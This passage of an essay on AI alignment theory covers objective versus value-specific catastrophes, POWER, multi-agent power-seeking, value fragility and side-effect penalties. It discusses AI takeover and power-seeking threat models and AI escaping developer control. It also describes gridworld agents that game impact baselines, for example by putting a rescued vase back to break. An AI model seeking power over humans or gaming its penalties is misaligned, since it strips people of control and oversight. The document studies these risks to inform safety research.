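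The effect of losing half the roads differs between the two distributions. In the first, another place is nearly always almost as good as the best one, so Ana would lose little. In the second, she loses everything for more than a third of the goals that had any value. Whether closing 50 roads is an objective catastrophe therefore depends on how picky the relevant agents are.

The trauma needs a slightly different calculation. POWER is calculated as if an agent always finds the best plan, so it can overstate what people are able to do. Someone who buys a lottery ticket could choose the winning numbers, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that uses the plan an agent would actually come up with for each goal. Suppose a trauma leaves Ana unable to plan, and she picks one of the 100 open roads at random. Her average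 reward under the first distribution is then 0.5, the same as if 99 of the roads had closed.

### What doesn't depend on the distribution

Some comparisons hold for every goal. If one flood closes the lake road and a larger flood closes that road and fifty others, the larger flood is at least as bad for everyone. Any place Ana could reach after the larger flood, she could also reach after the smaller one. The larger flood therefore ruins at least as large a share of goals, whatever the distribution of goals.

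This doesn't work for floods that close different roads. If everyone in town wants only to swim, closing the lake road ruins every goal, while closing the other 99 roads ruins none. The loss of one road can therefore be a shared catastrophe if the distribution over goals gives enough weight to swimming.

The orbit argument is still informative here. For any 100 rewards with a single highest value, the best place is somewhere other than the lake in 99 per cent of the possible ways to assign the rewards to the places. In those cases, the flood that closes 99 roads lowers the highest reward Ana can get, and the flood that closes the lake road doesn't. In the remaining 1 per cent, only the flood that closes the lake road lowers it.

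The orders don't show how much Ana loses or how likely each order is. If every place is worth between 0.99 and 1 to her, even the flood that closes 99 roads is a minor nuisance. Turner and colleagues count each rearrangement equally, but they acknowledge that some are more likely than others to be the goal of a real system, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If Ana wants to swim, she is in the 1 per cent, and her loss is no smaller because her goal is unusual.

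Averages and shares can also rank states in opposite orders. In one environment that Turner and colleagues describe, an agent chooses between two states, one with a POWER of 3/4 and the other with a POWER of 2/3. The second is the better choice for two-thirds of goals, because going to the state with higher POWER first would be a detour. The average also depends on how we scale each goal. If one goal has rewards in the millions and the rest have rewards between 0 and 1, that goal can determine the average almost by itself. A share gives each goal its weight in the distribution regardless of scale, but it doesn't count a loss that falls just short of δ.

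### Goals that gain from the asteroid

The asteroid doesn't ruin every goal that people care about. Andrew Jacob Sauer, who raised the choice between a harmful AI and a paperclip maximiser in the comments on *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, pointed out that an asteroid strike would end torture. It would also achieve almost every other negative goal, meaning a goal that something should not happen. Humans may never abolish torture completely, but a planet without people has none, so the asteroid raises attainable utility for anyone whose only goal is to end torture.

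Turner's comparison with the word "good" deals with differences in severity, but it doesn't settle how many goals the asteroid ruins. In the town with a hundred places, the only place left after the worst flood is the best for just 1 per cent of goals, because the rewards are independent. But a dead planet has no torture, no wars and no tied shoelaces, so it is the best or nearly the best outcome for negative goals about quite different things. If half of the weight in a distribution went to such goals, the asteroid could ruin at most the other half.

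Calling the asteroid an objective catastrophe therefore assumes that most of the weight belongs to goals that need something to exist or continue. This assumption is reasonable for humans, who want to prevent torture but also want to live, and who would lose a great deal if torture ended only because they died. It is less obvious for possible agents in general, since every goal of bringing something about has an opposite goal of preventing it.

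The asteroid is also far from the worst thing that could happen. Sauer contrasted it with an AI whose utility function makes it want to harm humans, which would be bad by every human standard, including the prevention of torture. The asteroid and such an AI might ruin a similar share of goals, because δ is a threshold and doesn't measure how far below r things fall.

### Counting goals and counting agents

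So far we have counted the goals of one agent in one position. When several agents want to control the same world, an event can ruin nearly every goal for some of them and help the others. If one AI takes over, humans lose the ability to survive on their own terms, build red cubes or do much else, while the AI becomes better able to do all of this.

Suppose humans and an AI are both at the junction with 100 roads, but only one party chooses where everyone goes. Their goals are drawn independently from the first distribution. While the humans choose, their average attainable utility is 0.9901 and the AI's is 0.5, because the humans' favourite place is random relative to the AI's goal. If the AI takes over, these figures are reversed. For the humans, the takeover has the same effect as closing 99 roads, cutting their attainable utility by at least half for 49.5 per cent of goals. The average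 over the two parties is 0.745 before and after the takeover.

The takeover is an objective catastrophe if we count goals from the humans' position, but it makes no difference to the average over both parties. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, warned that a powerful agent that pursued its own goal while avoiding objective catastrophes would still have a reason to dethrone humans, since that is about the worst thing for humans that isn't bad for agents in general. Turner replied that he only considered the concept useful and wasn't proposing to have an agent optimise for avoiding objective catastrophes.

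Counting individual agents doesn't solve the problem. If each person counts as one agent and so does the AI, nearly all agents lose from the takeover. But if the AI then runs 20 billion copies of itself, the losers become a minority, although nobody's position has improved.

Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to games with several players in a research project that Turner mentored. In a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, one player can gain only if another loses. Stavrianos proved that the sum of the players' POWER is at least this total, and equals it only when every player is responding as well as possible to the others.

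Chess illustrates the result. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the rewards add up to 0. Two beginners make mistakes, so each could win by playing perfectly against the other's actual moves, and their POWER adds up to 2. As they improve, each has fewer mistakes to exploit, and the sum falls towards 0. Stavrianos calls this "power-scarcity". It suggests that a gain in power for one capable agent tends to be a loss for others, at least when their interests are completely opposed. Humans and an AI may have some interests in common, and Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards can all have maximum power at once.

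One way to keep the two counts apart is to count goals separately for each human, and only then combine the humans. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do this in a proposed objective for AI systems. A goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in, and the person's capability for that goal is the discounted probability of reaching it. This probability depends on a model of how people really behave, so a trauma that stops someone from planning reduces it. The person's power is then

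I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals, C is the capability for each goal, and ζ is greater than 1. Someone who can reach any of 64 goals with certainty has log₂ 64, or 6, bits of power. With ζ at the suggested value of 2, two certain options are worth 1 bit, and four options that each succeed half the time are worth none.

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use the formula

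P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum now runs over all humans. The parameter ξ controls how much a loss for the least powerful people matters. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 6 bits each, so P is −log₂(1/64 + 1/64), or 5. If one of them is left with a single attainable goal and therefore 0 bits, P falls below 0, no matter how powerful the other becomes. The AI's own power isn't in the sum at all, so an AI that took everyone's options for itself could not make up for it with its own gains.

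This handles the takeover better than an average over all agents, but only because Heitzig and Potham decided in advance that only humans count. Their method also needs a list of possible goals, which plays the same role as a goal distribution. If we replace "being at the lake" with "being at the north end" and "being at the south end", someone who can reach both ends has one more attainable goal, even though the lake hasn't changed.

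### Deaths and dollars

Lawmakers can define catastrophe in physical terms, without specifying a distribution over goals. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does this for risks from the most powerful AI models. The Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

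The policy archive AGORA reproduces the statute as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

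- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

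This definition is objective in a different sense from Turner's, because anyone can count deaths and dollars without knowing what the victims wanted. Developers need such a test because they must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, which is too little time to estimate attainable utility for a representative sample of goals.

The exact number is still a choice. The threshold was more than 100 people in an earlier version of the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and more than 50 by the time of the Assembly's later analysis. Neither figure marks a natural boundary. The choice of units also reflects human concerns, since a measure based on the interests of trout would presumably count rivers instead.

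By counting deaths and dollars, the statute very roughly measures some of the same losses as a count over goals. Dead people can achieve almost none of their goals, and money helps with so many goals that Turner and colleagues use it as an example of power.

The two approaches classify some events differently. An AI that stole $1.1 billion from one bank in a single unsupervised attack would meet the statute's threshold, although most people's attainable utility would hardly change. A thousand separate incidents that each killed ten people would not meet it, much as people don't see a year's road deaths as one catastrophe. An AI that escaped its developer's control and took over without bloodshed might still qualify because of the property it seized. But if it left people their homes and money and made all the important decisions from then on, it would fall outside the statute's definition,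 even if humans could no longer pursue most of their goals.

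## Whether human catastrophes are mostly objective

Turner thinks that most human catastrophes involve a loss of power, as a bloodless AI takeover would. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, he argues that people who still have energy, resources, time, manpower and competence can build a better future, and that no trivial event could stop them the way a tied shoelace stops the shoelace agent. If he is right, most human catastrophes are objective, because they ruin human goals by taking away things that nearly every other goal needs too.

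The argument relies on three features of human values. Much of what people care about adds up over space and time, so something bad in one place doesn't stop them from making things better in another. People also value many different things and can lose one without losing the rest. And they often care more about what the universe is like than about its exact history, so hardly any past event can spoil everything that follows.

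### Fish, promises, atrocities and a distant colony

Suppose a fish species found only in Ana's lake dies out. This is a permanent loss of 0.1 per cent for someone who values a thousand species equally and adds up their value, but a value-specific catastrophe for an agent that cares only about this fish. Most people are more like the first, though they may still care a great deal about extinctions in general. The Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) lists widespread species loss among the reasons environmentalists may see the present world as a moral catastrophe. Losing very many species would also be partly an objective catastrophe, because a collapse of fisheries and pollinating insects would deprive people of food, which they need for almost everything else.

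Promises are a harder case for Turner because they depend on history. If Ana promised her late grandmother never to sell the family boat and then sells it, buying it back won't make it true that she kept her word. Turner says human preferences don't seem to contain "arbitrary deontological landmines", meaning rules whose violation would ruin everything else. Ana's preference is a rule about history, but it has limited weight. If breaking the promise loses her 5 units of utility and the rest of her life offers 1,000, she has lost half a per cent. Turner's argument allows people to care about history, as long as no single fact about it outweighs most of what they can still achieve.

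Turner argues that if human goals were as delicate as the shoelace agent's, learning that a particular thing had once happened would partially ruin the whole universe for us forever. He thinks this is unrealistic, but many people would say something like it about slavery. Moorhouse and MacAskill go further, arguing that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in the midst of a moral catastrophe, often without anyone recognising it. Past events may therefore have already partially ruined the universe for us in the way Turner finds unrealistic.

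His conclusion can still hold despite this. Past slavery is part of every future that is still possible, so it lowers the value of all of them equally and doesn't affect how much people can still improve things. Someone who believes the past was unforgivable can also believe the next century could be wonderful.

Suffering that continues out of reach is different. Suppose some settlers leave for a distant star and found a society that will torture its inhabitants for millions of years, and nobody on Earth can ever catch up with them. The best future that people on Earth could bring about was worth 100, and the colony's suffering is worth −300. People on Earth can still produce their 100, as Turner's point about adding up value implies, but the best attainable total is now −200. The attainable utility of anyone who cares about the colony has fallen sharply, while their ability to survive, build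 red cubes or look at blue things hasn't changed.

This is a value-specific catastrophe, and the value is compassion, which is a common one. It shows that additive values guarantee that people can make things better, but not that they can make them good. But it requires an enormous amount of suffering that nobody can reach, and people who keep their power can usually intervene before things get that bad.

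On some moral views, far smaller amounts of suffering are decisive. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss views that limit how good things can be and separately limit how bad they can be. For example, let G and B be the numbers of good and bad planets, let f(x) = 1 − e^(−x), and let the value of a civilisation be f(G) − f(B). A million good planets have a value of practically 1. Ten bad planets among them, only one in 100,000, reduce this almost to 0. The bad planets would make no noticeable difference if we subtracted them from the good ones before applying f. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the separate limits more natural.

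A reader of Turner's post suggested that human values might be more robust than they seem because many of them are about keeping one's abilities. For instance, people want autonomy and competence, which both help with other goals. Even boredom might be useful, since someone who repeats a single experience forever can't avoid disasters. Turner thought that evolution had at least selected some human values for this reason.

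### Fragile values and fragile ability

Boredom is also the best-known example on the other side. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals that reliably inherit the details of human morality shape it. He imagined a mind with almost all human values except the desire to avoid repetition, which would find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A second mind wants the feeling of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether it discovers, loves or befriends anything. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them.

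Each mind lacks only one part of human values, yet Yudkowsky thinks the loss makes the future worthless, or nearly so. A superintelligent mind would not see this as a mistake, because it would judge its goals by the values it has. Yudkowsky also doesn't expect every mind to develop boredom just because trying new things is useful. Most agents that maximise expected utility would explore only as much as efficiency required, then repeat the best option they had found.

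*In Praise of Boredom* shortlists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities. Without any one of them, most of the future's expected value would be lost, but humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved all three. This suggests that the target is somewhat larger than a detailed copy of human morality.

Turner quotes the passage on boredom and agrees that human values are complicated and fragile, but he denies that people's ability to achieve them is fragile. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. That definition compares two sets of values, whereas Turner's claim is about how many events could prevent people from acting on one set.

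Suppose Ana wants to swim and has a car, a map and several lakes to choose from. If a flood closes one road, she can take another, so her ability to get to a lake is robust. Now suppose she lets someone else drive, who knows that she likes sunshine, quiet and deep, clear water, but not that she needs to be able to climb out. He takes her to a flooded quarry with sheer walls, which is better than any lake by every preference he knows. A driver with nearly the same values as Ana takes her somewhere terrible, so her values are fragile even though her ability is robust.

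Yudkowsky uses the same image when he says that people can't let go of the steering wheel and still end up with anything of value. In his examples, something with different values is in control and humans can no longer correct it. Turner would also call this an objective catastrophe, because humans have lost the ability to achieve almost any goal of their own. The fragility of human values explains why losing control would be so bad for humans, but it isn't evidence that they would do badly while they kept it.

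### Keeping power and using it badly

People could keep control of the future and still steer it toward the wrong outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill examine how easily this could happen. They assign extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, defining the latter as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "mostly-great" future is worth more than 0.5, so a guarantee of it is better than a coin toss between extinction and the best feasible future.

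Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy people, ample freedom, no war, a restored natural world and very little suffering. It sounds at least mostly great, but it might be far too small. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, filling the Milky Way with flourishing lives achieves only one 20-billionth of the possible value. The utopia might also treat conscious software as property, or fill the world with blissful machines that have no knowledge or autonomy. But if bliss is all that matters, the mistake would be refusing to build those machines. The inhabitants might be perfectly content in each case.

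Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be closer to the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, than to their sum. Their toy model treats the factors as independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. One future in a thousand has a value of at least 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent have at least half that value. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.73 but a value of 0.03.

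If this is right, having many sources of value isn't the safeguard that Turner describes. When values add up, each extra source makes losing the others less serious, but when they multiply, a low score on any one factor is enough to make the total low. An event that put one factor permanently out of reach would be a value-specific catastrophe. But people who keep their power can usually improve a low score. The citizens of the common-sense utopia could settle more galaxies or free the software, so their attainable utility is still high.

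Moorhouse and MacAskill also assume in their estimates that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes. Their sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, warns against inferring that mostly-great futures are very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for them. A future can also fall far short of the best without being a disaster. One contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be vastly better than today.

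Turner's list of what people need includes competence. If competence includes knowing what is valuable and caring enough to pursue it, his claim is almost true by definition. Otherwise, people can have all the power they need and waste it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this may already be happening. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and they say this may outweigh most or all of the recent gains in human wellbeing. On that view, human power has grown enormously over the past few centuries, but the world may be little or no better.

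Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) separates the two kinds of loss. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with a catastrophe counting as 0. An action that changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ changes expected value by

(P₁ − P₀)·K₀ + P₁·(K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the action's effect on the risk of catastrophe, and the second is its effect on how well things go otherwise. In Forethought's example, a strong world government would eliminate a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make civilisation permanently 5 per cent less valuable. If K₀ is 100, the first term is +1 and the second is −5, so the government would do more harm than good, even though it would seem worth having if we considered only the risk of catastrophe.

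Bad use of power becomes a loss of ability once nobody can reverse it. Forethought imagines an immortal dictator who learns what is morally valuable and doesn't care, or who avoids learning it so as not to be persuaded. This would be an objective catastrophe for the population, who could not reverse the dictator's choices.

But people might also lock in a mediocre future without losing anything by their own standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people could alter their own preferences, and their children's, to be satisfied with very little. Later generations would get everything they wanted. By present values, most of the future's potential would be lost, although nobody had taken power from anyone. This is the most plausible way for a human catastrophe to be value-specific, and Turner's argument doesn't rule it out.

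### Near-copies of human values

If people give an AI control, we need to know how closely its values must match theirs. Cross and colleagues at Dovetail Research modelled this in August 2026. In their model, researchers train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, then let it optimise the world without further correction.

Let X be the set of possible states of the world, f(x) the value of state x to humans, g(x) its value to the agent, and k the agent's optimising power. When k is 0, each state keeps its initial probability. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability is on the states where g is highest. The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, multiplies the initial probability of each state by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

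Cross and colleagues call g η-catastrophic for f if, for every initial distribution p and every optimiser Ω,

lim sup E[f(x)] ≤ η as k → ∞,

where x is drawn from Ωₖ(g, p), the distribution that results from optimising g with power k. In other words, however the agent goes about optimising, expected human value ends up no higher than η in the limit. Here η is a level of human value, below that of the best state. It is not a fraction of a loss, as it is for Marklund and colleagues. If η is the lowest value that f can take, g is simply catastrophic.

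Their railway example has two trains approaching a junction and an agent that controls two switches.

| What the trains do | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with humans about three of the four states. If all four are equally likely at first, expected human value is 0.5. A Boltzmann optimiser with k = 10 causes a crash 70 per cent of the time, and expected human value falls to 0.26. With k = 50, the chance of a crash is over 99 per cent and expected human value is about 0.006.

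The first theorem covers any finite set of states and a test which ensures that f and g differ in at most a fraction β of them. If humans consider no state perfect (worth 1), and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic g can pass the test exactly when

β ≥ 1/|X|,

where |X| is the number of states. For the railway this is 1/4. With 20 switches there are over a million states, and the researchers would have to rule out a disagreement about even one of them.

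If humans consider m states perfect, and f takes at least three different values, the condition becomes β ≥ (m + 1)/|X|. A catastrophic g then has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as one of the worst. But an agent can choose a catastrophe even if its values don't count as catastrophic. If humans and the agent both gave 1.0 to the trains going straight, and the agent was wrong only in giving 1.0 to the crash as well, it would be indifferent between the two outcomes. Its values wouldn't count as catastrophic because some optimisers would send the trains straight, but others would choose the crash.

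In the second theorem, a state is a point in an n-dimensional cube, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms. The value functions f and g are both continuous and range from 0 to 1. The test ensures that, for a state sampled from a probability density, f and g differ by more than α with a probability below β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every f and any positive α and β, a catastrophic g can pass this test. They construct g by copying f and adding a spike at one of the worst states. The spike is so high that the agent prefers this state to all others, and so thin that the test will almost never sample a state within it.

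The third theorem gives a test for something closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Human value depends on a list of attributes, such as happiness or the number of cats, and increases with each of them. The agent cares about all the same attributes but may trade them off differently. The Pareto frontier consists of the states (including limits of possible states) where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. If the attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic g exists exactly when some state on this frontier is worth η or less to humans.

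Suppose two attributes, a and b, cannot be negative and must satisfy a² + b² ≤ 1. Humans value 2a + b, so the best state is worth about 2.24 to them. An agent that maximises a + 2b chooses a state worth 1.79 to humans, or 80 per cent of the best. The worst point on the frontier for humans is a = 0, b = 1, which is worth 1, or 45 per cent of the best. Some agent that cares about both attributes would choose that point, but none would choose a = b = 0, which is worth nothing to humans. The damage therefore depends on the shape of the frontier. In Cross and colleagues' restaurant example, an agent that values both satisfied customers and meals served may sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

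These theorems prove that catastrophic near-copies of human values exist, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say that the spiked function isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural functions that pass a strong test to be well aligned. Calculating the probability of a catastrophe would also require a probability distribution over the value functions that training could produce. An obvious candidate is a simplicity prior, which makes a function more likely if a shorter program can compute it, since there is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. But this prior, like the orthogonal value, depends on the programming language, and by choosing a suitable language anyone can make the probability of a given catastrophic function almost as high or as low as they like.

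They also depend on how one measures closeness. If g were within ε of f in every state, an agent that chose the best state by its own values would choose one at most 2ε worse for humans than the state they wanted, because it could overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. The railway agent isn't close in this sense, because it misjudges the value of the crash by 1.0. Nobody can check every state of the real world, which is why the researchers in the model test a sample. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* approaches the same difficulty by estimating how much information about human preferences a safe objective needs.

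In all of these models, humans do nothing after deployment. If a signaller could still reset the switches before the trains arrived, the state worth 0.9 would remain attainable whatever the agent valued. The theorems are about fragile values, and they imply catastrophe because they assume that people have already given up control.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's conjecture about why people might lose control is that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." He calls a reward function aligned if all its Blackwell-optimal policies do what people want. A Blackwell-optimal policy is one that stays optimal as the agent cares more and more about the future.

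Turner derives the conjecture from two claims. The first is that humanity's long-term attainable utility remains reasonably high as long as humans control the future. The second is that, realistically, an agent has an incentive to take control from humans only to gain power for its own goal. The first claim restates the argument about human ability and has the same exception, since people could control everything within their reach and still be unable to help the distant colony.

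Turner acknowledges other exceptions. An agent whose only optimal policy is to do nothing has an unaligned goal but causes no catastrophe. An agent with an "evil" reward function, which values harm to humans for its own sake, would cause one even without seeking power. An AI could also cause one by accident, for example by mismanaging a power grid and triggering a nuclear war. Turner considers only a single capable AI, not the combined effects of many people deploying such systems.

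Joe Collman, a reader of the post, thought the wording was too strong. People teleported to the moon tend to die because of a lack of oxygen, but they wouldn't necessarily live if they had it. Collman suggested saying instead that if the optimal policy for a non-evil goal is catastrophic, this is because of power-seeking. This version doesn't imply that catastrophic policies are common. Collman worried that readers would accept this weaker claim and then draw conclusions that only the stronger one supports.

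The weaker claim is enough to explain why an AI catastrophe would probably be objective for humans. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would take land, energy and control over decisions, which humans need for almost everything, rather than target friendship or music in particular. The claim does not address how likely such a takeover is.

### Would an AI seek that much power?

Thorstad thinks the usual arguments don't show that human catastrophes are mostly objective. His main point is that three claims are easy to confuse: that power may help with a wide range of goals, that many intelligent agents may therefore pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for existential risk requires the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because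 he also cares about other people and the law.

In his 2024 paper, Thorstad complained that theorems about power-seeking mostly prove something other than the third claim, such as that agents avoid being shut down. The theorems also concern agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but model their minds with simple forms of reinforcement learning. They assume almost nothing about the designers, who will presumably use some judgement, or about whether the agents have any moral understanding. Some of the dangers they identify may also have easy technical fixes.

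*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) illustrates the last point with a place called Dreamland. If an agent can either shut down or settle permanently in one of three rooms, and the reward for each state is random, shutting down is best for a quarter of goals. If Dreamland replaces the shutdown state, and consists of 97 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep in slightly different ways, the same reasoning implies that Dreamland is best for 97 per cent of goals and that designers could therefore make most agents harmless by telling them about it.

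A defender of the theorems might reply that a sophisticated agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it implies that we can't predict what an agent will do from the number of states, so it hardly matters that shutdown is a single state. This is again the problem of how finely to describe states, and I think only facts about the world can resolve it.

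Steel and electricity are useful for many goals, no matter how anyone describes the states. The evidence for this comes from facts about steel and electricity, and counting reward functions adds little to it.

Thorstad's other new objection concerns the rearranged rewards that Turner and colleagues base their count on. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has, so the rearrangements matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. One could swap these numbers, and add blackmail and murder to the list to create many more bad rearrangements, but he would be no more likely to rob her. An agent that can learn values from training data that people have chosen reasonably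 well may be in a similar position.

The 2026 paper also challenges the informal argument that misaligned agents will disempower humanity because their values are wrong. An agent that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but poses no threat. A misaligned agent would be dangerous only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or cared enough about something else to outweigh that concern. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do with real power, but it counts against the idea that such systems must take every instruction literally.

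The green tea example is compatible with Cross and colleagues' theorems, in which tiny errors can be catastrophic, because the errors are small in different ways. The tea lover is slightly wrong about many states, while the railway agent is completely wrong about one. Neither paper settles the empirical question of which kind of error training tends to produce.

Turner has since changed his mind about part of the framework. In a note added to the post on his website, he warns that the post treats reward functions as "specifying goals", which he now calls a misconception that can seriously damage one's understanding of AI. In many cases, he says, a reward signal works more like a learning rate for each piece of data, determining how strongly that piece changes the system. A network rewarded for making paperclips becomes more likely to repeat whatever computations led to them, but it needn't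 come to want paperclips or reward.

This weakens the link between the conjecture and real AI systems. The conjecture describes the best policies for various reward functions, but a system trained on one of those functions may have a different goal, several conflicting goals, or nothing that should be called a goal. The definition of catastrophe is unaffected, because people have goals whether or not neural networks do.

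## What the distinction means for impact measures

If most human catastrophes take away things needed for nearly every goal, designers may be able to prevent them without knowing exactly what people value. Impact measures rely on this possibility. They penalise an agent for changing how much it could achieve for a chosen set of goals, and the measure becomes useless if that set includes every goal.

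### Protecting every goal

Suppose a robot can do nothing or take one of several other actions. Its designer penalises each action by the largest loss of attainable utility it causes for any goal, compared with doing nothing. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and the goals include history-based ones. One such goal assigns 1 to every history in which the robot does nothing at this step, and 0 to all others. Attainable utility for this goal is 1 if the robot does nothing and 0 if it acts. Every action except doing nothing therefore gets the largest possible penalty, 1, while doing nothing gets 0.

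The robot now gets the same penalty for watering a plant as for burning down Ana's library. If the penalty has a low weight, the robot takes whichever action earns the most reward. If the weight is high, the robot never moves. No weight makes it prefer watering the plant to burning down the library. In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) also concluded that an agent can't do anything at all if it avoids everything that could have a large irreversible impact for some utility function.

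Even doing nothing makes some goals impossible to achieve, such as the goal that the robot moves now. Doing nothing gets no penalty only because the designer chose it as the baseline.

An impact penalty averaged over goals doesn't distinguish between actions if every history counts equally. Suppose the world is deterministic, the robot has the same number of possible actions at each of a fixed number of steps, and every history has an independent random utility. Then the same number of histories can follow each action, so on average every action changes attainable utility by the same amount. A useful penalty therefore has to give some goals more weight than others.

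Engineers have a similar problem with real robots. Bovitz (2026), in *New AI Lets Robots Decide Which Collisions Are Safe*, reports that most robots learn to avoid touching anything, so a standard robot that reaches into a cluttered fridge will freeze even if only an empty water bottle is in its way. Researchers at the University of Southern California have built a system that judges from context which contacts are risky. A plastic bottle is safe to touch on its own, for example, but not when it stands next to a glass one. The robot can move because it has some information about which collisions people would mind.

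### Relative reachability

One way to choose the goals is to have one for each state of the world and weight them all equally. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, did this at the AI company DeepMind. They define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as γᴺ if the agent needs N steps to get there, and 0 if it can't get there at all. (If chance is involved, R is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves.) The penalty is the average loss of reachability,

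d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and the sum runs over all |S| states x. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β·d, where β is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room from left to right, with a vase in its path. There are four states, defined by which side the robot is on and whether the vase is intact. With γ = 1, every reachability is 1 or 0. If the robot stays where it is, it can still reach all four states. If it runs into the vase, it can reach only the two in which the vase is broken, so d is 2/4, or 0.5. If it walks around the vase, d is 0.

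Earlier methods based the penalty only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so it was the same for breaking one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability penalises greater damage more, but not in proportion. In a room with ten vases, breaking k of them makes a fraction 1 − 1/2ᵏ of the states unreachable. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, and the other nine together add slightly less than that.

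The calculation doesn't depend on anyone caring about vases. If each state also records whether a certain twig in the garden is intact, snapping the twig makes half the states unreachable too. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care much more about being able to reach some states than others. They suggest giving each state a weight, which an agent could learn from human feedback.

The weight β is meant to separate side effects from intended effects. A robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. β should be small enough that the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but large enough that the robot won't run into the vase to save a few seconds. Choosing β therefore requires some idea of how much the task matters compared with the damage.

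### What to compare an action with

Krakovna and colleagues showed in small gridworlds that the choice of baseline state s′ also matters. They scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the undesired behaviour as 0, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

In one world, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone and scored 0.8. An agent with a relative reachability penalty that used the starting state as the baseline took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. Many states become unreachable once the person eats the sushi, and the penalty applies no matter who caused the loss.

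An impact measure can avoid this problem by using as its baseline the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted, but this creates another problem. In a second world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the world differs from the baseline for as long as the vase stays intact. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

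The third option is to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. This "stepwise" baseline prevented both kinds of behaviour, but doing nothing isn't always harmless. If a robot driving on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, so it isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. The baseline value in Marklund and colleagues' definition of catastrophe similarly depends on what would happen without the agent.

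In a third environment, a box blocked the agent's path. Without a penalty, the agent pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it. With the relative reachability penalty, the agent pushed the box to a spot where it could still be retrieved, and the agent scored close to 1.

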